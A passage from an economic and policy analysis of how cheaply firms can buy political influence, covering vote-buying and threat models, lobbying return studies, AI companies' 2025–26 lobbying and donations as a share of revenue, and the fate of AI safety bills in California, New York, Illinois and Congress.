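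If a rival would pay up to $100 million to keep the law as it is, the government can refuse the exemption, collect $100 million and avoid the $20 million loss. The company has to match that total, so C rises to $120 million. The rival loses and pays nothing, but its offer has made the exemption six times as expensive. If the company's opponents could together offer more than $480 million, C would exceed V and the company would have to give up.

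The low price in this example depends on some generous assumptions. One is that the government counts the company's gain as part of public welfare. If it cared only about the $520 million that everyone else loses, an unopposed exemption would cost $520 million, more than it is worth to the company. Another is that the company can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Song (2008), in *Protection for Sale*, objects that the model gives lobbies complete control of the agenda and ignores the legislature. A minister who could bargain would ask for a share of the $480 million.

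The value of *a* matters most. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, estimated it from US trade barriers in 1983 and found that the government gave public welfare between 50 and 88 times the weight it gave contributions. If *a* were 50, the exemption would cost $1 billion, twice what it was worth, and the company could win only policies that did very little net harm. That estimate is doubtful. Imai, Katayama and Krishna (2006), in *Protection for Sale or Surge Protection?*, simulated a world in which governments just protect organised industries from sudden surges of imports. The usual statistical test, applied to the simulated data, still gave results that fitted the Grossman and Helpman model. The model explains why *C* need not follow *V*, but nobody can use it to calculate an actual price.

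Competition among politicians could push the price of influence down further. Marginal Revolution's *The Tullock paradox* argues that more than one coalition can usually deliver a policy, so a coalition that demands too much will lose out to a cheaper one. Ansolabehere later accepts, in Cato Unbound's *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?*, that a single firm courted by many politicians could get a great deal for very little, but says that a single politician whom many firms needed could just as well charge them heavily and do nothing. He thinks that in practice both firms and politicians face competition, so firms get ordinary returns, which he calls "modest, at best".

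### Paying only for the deciding vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that corrupting a committee can cost almost nothing, even though there are more people to pay than with a single official.

Imagine a committee of five that decides by majority. A company has a proposal that would cost each member $1 million, so all five are against it. The company promises each of them $100 for a yes vote, plus $1 million if that vote turns out to be decisive, which happens only when exactly two of the other four vote yes. A member who thinks it over will find three possibilities:

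- At most one of the others votes yes. The proposal fails whatever she does, and voting yes earns her $100.
- Exactly two of the others vote yes. Her yes vote passes the proposal and costs her $1 million, but the company pays her $1,000,100.
- Three or four of the others vote yes. The proposal passes whatever she does, and voting yes earns her $100.

She is $100 better off voting yes in every case, and so is every other member, so the proposal passes five to none. No single vote was decisive, because the proposal would still have passed four to one if any one member had voted no. The company therefore owes only $500 in total, while the members together have lost $5 million. Agreeing beforehand to vote no would not protect them, because each member would still gain by breaking the agreement.

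This scheme works only if the company can see how everyone voted and make each payment depend on the other members' votes. If it can pay only a flat price for a yes vote, it has to cover the full loss of three members, so C is $3 million. C is also $3 million if the ballot is secret and the company can base payments only on the result.

It also weakens when members have to answer for their own votes. Suppose a yes vote costs a member $200,000 in lost support at home, whether or not the proposal passes. The company can still arrange for all five to vote yes so that nobody is decisive, but it must now pay each member $200,000, so C is $1 million. If voters' punishment for a yes vote is $2 million instead, buying all five votes would cost $10 million. It is then cheaper to buy only three and pay each member $3 million, which covers the $2 million punishment and the $1 million loss from the proposal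 passing, so C is $9 million. In general, the company pays either five times the punishment or three times the sum of the punishment and the loss, whichever is less.

Dal Bó discusses other defences against the scheme. Requiring unanimity defeats it because every vote is then decisive. Party discipline helps if members can commit to punishing defectors. Capture is also no longer free when there is a second buyer, but even a small cost of entering the contest may keep that buyer away.

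No company could openly offer legislators such a contract, because it would be a bribe, and a secret promise of $1 million would be hard to believe. But a cruder offer can exploit the same weakness. In an example from *Buying voters* (2024), each of three members privately dislikes a proposal by an amount equally likely to be anything up to $1 million. A flat offer of just under $300,000 to each member ensures that the proposal passes, at a total cost of about $890,000. Fully compensating two members who disliked it as much as possible would cost $2 million. The members accept less because each expects the others to accept, in which case refusing would not change the result.

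In practice, the accountability result means that members are cheapest to influence when the company can follow their votes and the public does not. This is more likely in a specialised committee than in a televised vote of the whole legislature.

### Threats that cost nothing when they work

A company can influence a politician with money it never spends. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) describes an interest group that gives the favourite in an election $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she does not support its policy. If she refuses, she loses $2,000 and faces $10,000 more in hostile spending, so she has as much reason to agree as if the group had offered her $12,000. Her opponent receives nothing but also has a reason to cooperate, because if he refuses, the group can raise its gift to the favourite to $10,000, which would hurt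 him by $8,000. The group spends $2,000 and gets support that would otherwise have cost it $20,000.

In a close race, both candidates fear the threat, so the group may not need to give anything. It saves its gifts for likely winners, whose support is worth more. Records of House elections from 1984 to 1990 fit this pattern. PACs that divided their money between the two parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, though the older models predict that they would. They gave mainly to candidates who won easily. However, groups might also give to safe winners simply to gain access to whoever will hold the seat, and the direct evidence that groups make such threats is anecdotal.

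Chamon and Kaplan apply their idea to the sugar industry in 1998. Eleven of its PACs had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could have threatened each of the 435 winners in the House with $110,000. Those threats total $48 million, 40 times what the industry's PACs actually gave in House races. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that including the threats reduces the value of the favours from about a thousand times the contributions to about ten times. But by their own figures, the sugar programme was worth about $2 billion over the two-year election cycle, which is more than 40 times the $48 million. Unspent threats could therefore account for much of the gap between what the industry gave and what it received, but not all of it.

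If this theory is right, spending is a poor and sometimes misleading measure of influence. A lower legal limit on donations weakens a group's threats, so the group may have to give more money even though it gains less influence. Independent advertising has no such limit, so a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, can threaten to spend far more than $10,000 against a politician. The threat still has to be believable, so wealth matters more in this model than in the others. A company needs the money even if it never spends it, and if a politician defies the threat, the company must either spend the money or be ignored next time.

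### Who pays for the lobbying

Even when influence is worth far more than it costs, someone has to pay for it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that members of a large group often fail to pursue an interest they all share, because each can enjoy the result without contributing to it. Suppose a tax break would be worth $500 million to an industry and would cost $20 million to obtain. With 100 equal firms, each stands to gain $5 million, so none will pay the $20 million alone, and each hopes the others will. With four equal firms, each stands to gain $125 million, so any one of them would profit from paying the full $20 million even if the others gave nothing.

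Slate Star Codex's *Too Much Dark Money In Almonds* proposes free riding as the general answer to Tullock's puzzle. By its count, all US spending on candidates, lobbying, think tanks and advocacy groups in 2018 came to about $2 billion less than the country's annual spending on almonds. Unlike someone buying almonds, a donor gets nothing unless many others donate too. The same reasoning applies to a company whose competitors would also benefit from any law it paid for.

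Free riding keeps spending low among the firms that would benefit, even though V is high. It also occurs among the people who would lose, which lowers C. As Stigler pointed out, each of them loses too little to pay attention. The sugar programme, for example, cost each American a little over $4 a year.

Olson expected groups with a few large members to avoid the free-rider problem, with the largest member often paying most of the cost. Bombardini, in *Firm heterogeneity and lobby participation*, connects this idea to Grossman and Helpman's model, which treated an industry as a single player, by letting each firm decide whether to lobby. The few frontier AI developers resemble the small groups Olson described. When they share an interest, such as lighter rules for all of them, one large developer may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign itself.

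### What lobbying has returned

To measure the return on lobbying, researchers need a policy whose value to each company is known, and a US tax law of 2004 provided one. The American Jobs Creation Act let companies bring foreign profits home for one year at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of the usual 35%. In *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009) used companies' audited accounts to work out how much they had saved, compared this with their lobbying spending, and found a return of more than $220 for every $1, or 22,000%. According to a newspaper story reposted in Tax Research UK's *22,000%* (2009), 93 companies had spent $283 million and saved more than $62 billion. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do firms lobby?* (2009) reported that the drug maker Eli Lilly alone spent $8.52 million and saved more than $2 billion.

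This figure is an average, the total savings divided by total spending on lobbying, and does not show that the lobbying produced the savings. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) describes the unusual circumstances that let the law pass. The World Trade Organization had ruled a US export subsidy illegal, and in March 2004 the European Union began to impose tariffs that would rise every month until Congress repealed the subsidy. Repeal would save the Treasury about $50 billion, which Congress could use for other tax relief in an election year. Without that money, a tax break for companies had been unlikely.

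Chen and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of additional lobbying. Companies with large profits abroad had reason both to lobby and to use the tax break, so the two would be correlated even if lobbying achieved nothing. The researchers therefore looked for a factor that would affect a company's lobbying but not how much it brought home, and chose the politics of the member of Congress who had historically received the most from the company's PAC. They reasoned that a company with a conservative ally needs to spend less on arguing for a tax cut. For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with about $32 million in tax savings. That is still a large return, though it is about a seventh of the earlier estimate and they designed their method to produce an upper limit. But a company with foreign profits could use the tax break whether or not it had lobbied, and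 comparing companies under a law that passed cannot show how much less likely the law would have been without their lobbying.

Many of the same companies then tried again and failed. From 2011, a coalition called WIN America, whose supporters included Apple, Google, Microsoft and Pfizer, campaigned for a second tax holiday. The Center for Public Integrity (2011) reported that the coalition and its members had spent millions of dollars and employed dozens of lobbyists to promote a measure that could cost the Treasury $40 billion to $80 billion over a decade. It later found that 68 of the bill's 80 sponsors had received more than $940,000 from companies linked to the campaign. In 2012 the coalition suspended its lobbying after spending $760,000 of its own money, according to Treasury & Risk's *Repatriation Tax Break Effort Ends* (2012). A return calculated that year would have been zero. Congress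 did cut the rate on accumulated foreign profits in 2017, as part of a general tax law.

Leaving out such failures makes lobbying look far more profitable than it is. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten coalitions each spend $2 million seeking a tax break worth $200 million, and one succeeds. A study of the winner will report a return of 100 to 1, but the return across all ten campaigns is 10 to 1. If one such tax break in twenty would have passed without any lobbying, the ten coalitions could have expected $100 million without spending anything, so the return on their $20 million falls to 5 to 1. Both corrections apply to the real studies. Mazza himself told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the 22,000% return is normal, and a report on the study from the public radio station WFIT (2012) noted that some companies probably lose money on lobbying.

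The economist Karam Kang avoided much of this problem in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016). She collected the federal energy bills of the 2007–08 Congress, including those that failed, and estimated how much lobbying changed each policy's chance of becoming law. The effect was statistically significant but very small. The average return was still more than 130% because the policies were worth so much. That is an excellent return, though far below 22,000%, and the estimate depends on her model of how companies decide what to spend.

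Small sums spent on lobbying can earn a high return even when C, the cost of actually bringing about the outcome a company wants, is high. Suppose that a bill is worth $1 billion to a company, and that $1 million of lobbying raises its chance of passing by 0.2 percentage points. The company gains $2 million on average from that $1 million. But even if every further million worked as well as the first, it would have to spend $250 million to raise the bill's chance of passing by 50 points.

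The political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues also studied lobbying that failed. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), they drew a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington and followed them for up to four years. Money seldom predicted who won, partly because rich and poor groups were often allies, which made the two sides more evenly matched than the individual groups. Policy did not change on most of the issues, so the side defending it usually won. Baumgartner and colleagues warn against concluding that money does not matter, because existing policy already reflects past victories by wealthy interests.

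### When influence is cheap

Taken together, the models and the studies suggest that C is low in particular circumstances, whatever the size of the company.

An organised opponent makes the most difference to the price of influence. In the Grossman and Helpman example, a single rival made the exemption six times as expensive without paying anything. The cheapest policies to obtain are therefore those whose costs are spread thinly across many people, as the cost of sugar is. A policy that helps one company at the expense of another large company will seldom be cheap.

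Influence also costs less when an issue has low salience, meaning that few voters notice it or let it decide their vote. A member of Dal Bó's committee risks nothing by voting yes if constituents don't notice. The airlines lost that protection in 1975, when Senate hearings turned high fares into a political issue.

Technical issues tend to have both of these features. A voter can understand a tax on sugar more easily than a change to the definition of a safety test, and an opponent may have to hire experts just to find out whether the change matters. In Dal Bó's model, even a small expense like this can keep a rival out. Legislators also have few staff who can handle technical questions. Hall and Deardorff (2006) see lobbying mainly as a gift of information and labour to legislators who already agree with the lobbyist.

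Finally, stopping a change costs less than bringing one about. A US bill has to pass committees, both chambers of Congress and the president, and its opponents need to stop it only once. If a bill had an even chance at each of four stages, it would become law about one time in sixteen with no lobbying at all, so a company that wants to block it starts with the odds in its favour. This helps a company that wants to keep AI rules few where few exist, but it helps the company's opponents once states have passed laws that only a new act of Congress can override.

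## How much do AI companies spend on influence, and what share of revenue is it?

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report their lobbying spending every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 23% more than in the second quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, as Gold reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

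Meta also spent more on lobbying in 2025 than any other company in any industry, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which gives annual totals for the five largest companies in the table. Anthropic's total is the sum of its quarterly filings, as reproduced in the LegiList database, and OpenAI's is an estimate from quarterly press figures. Most of the 2026 figures come from Issue One, a political reform group, and two Axios reports, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

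| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | One quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $5.9 million (third) |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $4.4 million (first) |
| Google (Alphabet) | $13.1 million | $5.3 million (second) |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $3.0 million (second) |
| Nvidia | $4.9 million | $1.25 million (second) |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million (second) |
| OpenAI | About $3 million | $1.2 million (second) |

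The two AI developers still spend far less on lobbying than Meta or Amazon, but their spending is growing much faster. Anthropic spent $250,000 in the last quarter of 2024 and almost eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026.

Published counts disagree. The second-quarter figures for Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia add up to $4.4 million, but the Project On Government Oversight's growth rate implies about $6.1 million. For the last quarter of 2025, Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic $1.1 million, while the company's own filing gives $840,000. Some counts probably add the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately, which a company's own total should already include. These differences barely change the share of revenue, because revenues are in the billions.

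### How many lobbyists work on AI

In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025. That was 26% of all federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022. They searched disclosures filed with the House for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms, and counted everyone who reported such work at least once in the year.

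The count includes anyone who mentioned AI even once, so a hospital's lobbyist who raised it once counts the same as someone who works on nothing else. It also misses some people, such as a lobbyist who wrote "energy infrastructure" when the real subject was data centres. The count is therefore better evidence of how widely AI comes up in Washington lobbying than of how hard AI developers are lobbying. More than 1,000 companies and other organisations reported lobbying on AI in 2025. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most lobbyists working on it, with 91, while Microsoft had 63 and Meta 55.

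Tanglis and O'Grady counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client and found that businesses and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the total. But businesses do not all want the same thing from AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* includes the music industry, which opposes AI developers, among the spenders.

Bloomberg Government also estimated that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter. In *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026), Oprysko reports a later Bloomberg Government estimate of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36% on a year earlier. The two estimates must use different methods, because growth of 36% implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the record reported for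 the last quarter.

### Lobbying as a share of revenue

Anthropic took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to the amended share prospectus that Nolan (2026) describes in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue for the quarter at about $10 billion, which is a less certain figure. If each company raised its lobbying by the same 23% as the group of three, Anthropic spent about $2.4 million and OpenAI about $1.5 million:

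- Anthropic: $2.4 million ÷ $17.0 billion = 0.014%
- OpenAI: $1.5 million ÷ $10 billion = 0.015%

Each company therefore spent about one dollar on federal lobbying for every $7,000 of sales. The growth assumption has little effect on this ratio. Even if OpenAI had spent the entire $7.5 million itself, its lobbying would have equaled only 0.075% of its sales.

OpenAI spent about 0.023% of its revenue on lobbying in 2025. Its revenue that year was $13.07 billion, according to audited accounts that a journalist obtained and The Deep Dive's *Leaked* (2026) summarises. Since then the company has roughly doubled its quarterly lobbying spending, but its revenue has grown faster, so the ratio has fallen by about a third. That fall probably doesn't mean OpenAI has less influence in Washington.

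Meta's ratio is just as unhelpful. Meta spent about 0.013% of its roughly $200 billion in 2025 revenue on federal lobbying, nearly the same share as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026. Yet Meta's lobbying budget for 2025 was more than eight times Anthropic's.

Older industries spend a larger share of their revenue on lobbying. Makers of medicines and other health products spend close to $400 million a year on federal lobbying, and US prescription drug sales are roughly half a trillion dollars after rebates, so their share is a little under 0.1%. US utilities were on course to spend $150 million on lobbying in 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in an OpenSecrets newsletter. Americans spend about as much on electricity as on medicines, so the utilities' share is about 0.03%. Both industry figures include trade associations, while those for OpenAI and Anthropic do not, so the real difference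 is smaller than it looks. Age may also explain some of it, since drug companies have had decades to build up their lobbying and Anthropic began lobbying only in 2023.

### Adding election money

Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation, including $20 million in late July 2026 (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Adding the July gift to Anthropic's estimated lobbying spending brings its third-quarter total to $22.4 million, or 0.13% of revenue, about nine times the share for lobbying alone. This increase depends on the timing of the gift, and a quarter without a large gift would show almost no change.

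OpenAI's total depends on whether it includes personal political donations from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The couple gave $25 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, but because the money was their own, it doesn't appear in OpenAI's accounts. If the company had paid, its lobbying and donations together would have come to about 0.2% of its 2025 revenue.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, their executives and their investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and other political groups ahead of the 2026 elections. It puts the US AI market's revenue at about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, more than $100 billion so far in 2026. For the industry as a whole, the donations are about 0.44% of the 2025 revenue and at most about 0.18% of the 2026 revenue. AI developers have put far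 more political money into elections than into registered lobbying.

### Why revenue misleads in both directions

A company whose investors cover its losses can spend more on politics than its revenue suggests. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, more than two and a half times its revenue. Such a company could increase its lobbying tenfold without more sales, and few of its investors would notice the expense.

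Revenue can also overstate what is left for politics, because most of it goes on computing power and other costs. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its lobbying came to 0.2% of the second-quarter profit. The company has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing. It still gave $20 million to Public First Action in the third quarter, despite the loss, so profit is no better than revenue as a guide to what it will spend.

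Wealth from AI company shares also funds influence. Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each, so a 1% stake in either is worth nearly $10 billion on paper. The donors it lists include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI. They can expect to gain through many companies from favourable rules, and their donations do not count as any one company's expense.

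The same valuations give a rough idea of the stake. If a law changed the value of a trillion-dollar company by 1%, V would be $10 billion. That is as much as OpenAI reportedly took in during the third quarter and more than 50 times the industry's election donations. The 1% is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how a particular AI law affects these valuations.

A company's allies also lobby for it. OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Data Center Coalition, a trade group that hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. The coalition's other members share the cost of its lobbying. Leaving out their money understates the lobbying done on an AI developer's behalf as a share of its revenue, but counting all of it would overstate that share, because the other members have their own interests.

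The lobbying totals for the largest companies, by contrast, overstate what they spend on AI lobbying. Meta, Amazon, Google, Apple and Microsoft also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, as Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) points out. Because Meta's $26.3 million covers these other issues too, and most of its revenue comes from advertising, nobody outside the company can work out what it spends on AI policy for each dollar it earns from AI.

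An industry total also hides disagreements between companies. Anthropic wants Congress to regulate AI more strictly. Earle reports that in a New York congressional primary, groups affiliated with Anthropic backed the state legislator Alex Bores, while a super PAC linked to OpenAI attacked him. The total counts both sides' spending, so it overstates the pressure in any one direction.

### What disclosure leaves out

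Most of what federal lobbying reports leave out would raise the ratio of spending to revenue. The biggest omission is probably spending in the states, which have passed most of the US laws aimed at frontier developers. Fortune (2026) notes that the usual totals cover only federal lobbying, though large technology companies also put a lot of time and money into state and local politics. For example, California's own disclosure system lists OpenAI as a sponsor of a committee called the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition (OpenAI, 2026). The filing is public, but the federal totals don't include the money.

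The figures also omit advertising aimed at the public, unless a company chooses to treat it as lobbying. Leaving it out understates the share of revenue spent on influence, but counting every advertisement would overstate it, because many are meant to sell a product. Grants to think tanks and universities are similarly hard to count. Some pay for research that the company has no role in, so the right figure is somewhere between zero and the full value of the grants.

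Nonprofits that do not name their donors can make the ratio of influence spending to revenue look too low or too high. It looks too low if a company gives secretly, and too high if the company discloses its gift and a researcher counts the money again when the nonprofit passes it on. For example, Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Bores. Adding that to Anthropic's $40 million could count some of Anthropic's money twice.

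Spending on unregistered advice is the hardest of these to estimate. US law generally requires someone to register as a lobbyist for a client only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for that client. A former official can suggest whom to call and what to say without coming near that threshold. Tanglis and O'Grady give an example that doesn't appear in lobbying data. It concerns electricity, which AI data centres need in huge amounts. Richard Glick once chaired the federal commission that regulates wholesale electricity markets. His consulting firm now represents the Data Center Coalition when PJM, which operates the power market for 13 states and Washington, DC, consults the companies affected by its rules.

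Some gifts go to a politician's own projects rather than to a campaign. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggests that donations to President Trump's White House ballroom, along with super PACs, may achieve more than ordinary lobbying while the White House sets most federal AI policy. Leaving out these gifts also makes the ratio of influence spending to revenue too low.

The missing amounts would have to be enormous to make influence spending a large share of revenue. If Anthropic spent ten times as much through hidden channels as on registered lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, its total, including the July donation, would be about $46 million, or 0.27% of revenue. The tenfold multiple is invented and probably too high.

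EU lobbying disclosures contain less information about cost than US ones, but more about access. Organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their own annual costs in the EU's transparency register, usually as a range, along with the number of staff involved. Meta declared about €10 million for 2024, well under half of what it spent in Washington the following year. The register's figures are also too low, because they largely leave out lobbying of national governments, which vote on EU laws. But the European Commission publishes a list of the meetings that commissioners and senior officials hold with lobbyists, including the date and subject. US lobbying reports list the agencies and chambers of Congress that a company approached, but not which officials it met or when.

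## What have AI companies gained from lobbying lawmakers?

Comparing what AI companies asked for with what became law is a better guide to what they gained from lobbying than spending records, which show only what they paid. Since 2024, companies that want lighter rules have seldom stopped a law. More often, the law has passed in a weaker form than its sponsors proposed. By December 2026, Congress had still not granted the companies' biggest request, which was to override state AI laws.

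| Measure | What companies seeking lighter rules wanted | What happened | Result for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (2024) | No law | Governor vetoed it | Win |
| SB 53, California (2025) | No state law, or fewer duties | Law passed without audits and with lower fines | Dilution |
| Federal moratorium (2025) | A ten-year ban on state AI laws | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Defeat |
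| RAISE Act, New York (2025–26) | A veto, or weaker terms | Rewritten on California's model | Dilution |
| Executive order (December 2025) | An end to strict state laws | Pressure on states, but no new statute | Partial win |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | No compulsory audits, judging by their position in California | Annual audits from 2028 | Defeat |
| EU rules on general-purpose models (2024–25) | Voluntary codes | Binding rules, with a softened code of practice | Defeat, then dilution |
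| EU rules on high-risk uses (2025–26) | A two-year pause | Delays of 12 to 16 months | Partial win |

The last column shows whether these companies got what they wanted. It doesn't show whether their lobbying caused this, or whether the public was worse off.

### California

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor* reported that legislators amended the bill following Anthropic's suggestions. One amendment removed most of the state's power to sue a developer for careless safety practices before they caused harm. Anthropic's chief executive,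 Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it, and Newsom vetoed it that September.

Opponents of SB 1047 got the veto they wanted, but Newsom may have had his own reasons for it. In his veto message, he criticized the bill's drafting because it singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. That can't be the whole explanation, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also reserves its main duties for the largest developers. SB 53 demanded much less of them, which probably mattered more. According to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, SB 1047 had been the main target of Silicon Valley's lobbyists and had unnerved prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. Even leading AI researchers disagree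 about whether the public lost. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, and Fei-Fei Li opposed it.

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, was mainly about disclosure. It required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protected employees who raised concerns. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee strengthened the bill because an expert working group convened by Newsom had recommended outside assessments. The committee added annual audits, starting in 2030, to check that developers followed their own plans. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) noted that the committee did this despite renewed industry objections.

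By early September, the bill no longer required audits. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists other late changes. Legislators cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million, let companies black out trade secrets in their safety reports, and required them to report the theft of a model only if it led to physical harm.

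The evidence that opponents caused this change is unusually direct. The Assembly committee's September analysis says that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns", and it lists the loss of the audits first among the changes. But it does not say which opponent obtained which change. Wiener's communications director told San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions among the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. The governor had already vetoed one bill, so Wiener had reason to make concessions even without lobbying.

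The companies did not get everything they asked for. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat a developer as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. The final law lets developers follow federal rules instead of California's only when reporting incidents, and only if a state office approves those rules.

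The public probably lost some protection from harm when the audits were dropped. Enforcement now depends on whistleblowers and on the incidents developers report, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. But the public still gained from duties on developers that no US state had imposed before, and the audits would not have begun for more than four years.

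### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It was stricter than California's SB 53 in several ways, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to sign or veto it. She proposed replacing the whole text with California's. A New York governor can sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards, and the terms are not public while they are being negotiated. Hochul negotiated with the sponsors and signed the bill in December on condition that it be amended.

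| | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing for training | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Not specifically covered |
| Unreasonably dangerous models | Developer may not release them | No ban |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
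| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |

Distillation means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a more capable one. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describe these changes. The amendment also delayed enforcement until January 2027.

The sponsors did win some concessions. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must do so when they reasonably believe that one has happened. New York also gets a new office to oversee developers. But San Francisco Public Press found that the amendment had copied California's narrower definition of an incident. Under that definition, the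 theft of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured, so the 72-hour deadline is much less useful because it applies only after the harm.

The industry had certainly pressed for weaker terms. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the two sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the negotiations. Lapowsky reports in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in New York. The super PAC linked to OpenAI was also attacking the other sponsor, Alex Bores. One of Lapowsky's sources, who had seen Hochul's edits, had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared the governor.

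The same article contains the best evidence against that view. Its sources say that Hochul's draft went further than New York's own tech lobby, Tech:NYC, had sought, and that the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. A governor simply following the lobbyists would not have done that. She may have wanted a text that another Democratic governor had already signed, at a time when President Trump was threatening to override state laws and some people were proposing SB 53 as a national standard. Tech:NYC (2025) did welcome the result, because it reduced the differences between states. Hochul's office denied that donations affected her decision, and they came from both sides, with Bores himself helping to raise almost $250,000 for her campaign.

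The lower cap saves a developer up to $9 million on a first violation, 30 times what the American Innovators Network spent in New York. But nobody knows what Hochul would have done without the campaign, and the figures for returns on tax lobbying have the same weakness. The comparison also leaves out the super PAC, which had more than $100 million to spend across the country.

Polls found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the RAISE Act, and 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received were in favour. Hochul could still weaken it with little political risk, because people can support a bill without basing their vote on it. Few voters were likely to choose a governor based on how the bill defined a safety incident.

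Illinois, by contrast, enacted SB 315 in July 2026, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028, two years before California's would have, so companies that kept audits out of California's law will still face them in Illinois. Events may explain the difference better than any change in lobbying. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Even White House officials who had dismissed such risks changed their tone. If Bullock is right, the announcement affected AI policy somewhat as the 1975 Senate hearings affected air fares, and made it politically harder to keep rules weak.

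### The campaign to override state laws

AI companies can fight state laws one at a time or ask Congress to preempt them all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state rules, and Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz also favoured preemption. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would have denied states money from a $500 million broadband fund unless they agreed to the pause, according to PYMNTS's *The 10-Year Ban on State AI Law Lives, At Least for Now* (2025). A late compromise shortened the pause to five years and exempted some laws, including those on children's safety online. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the pause from the bill.

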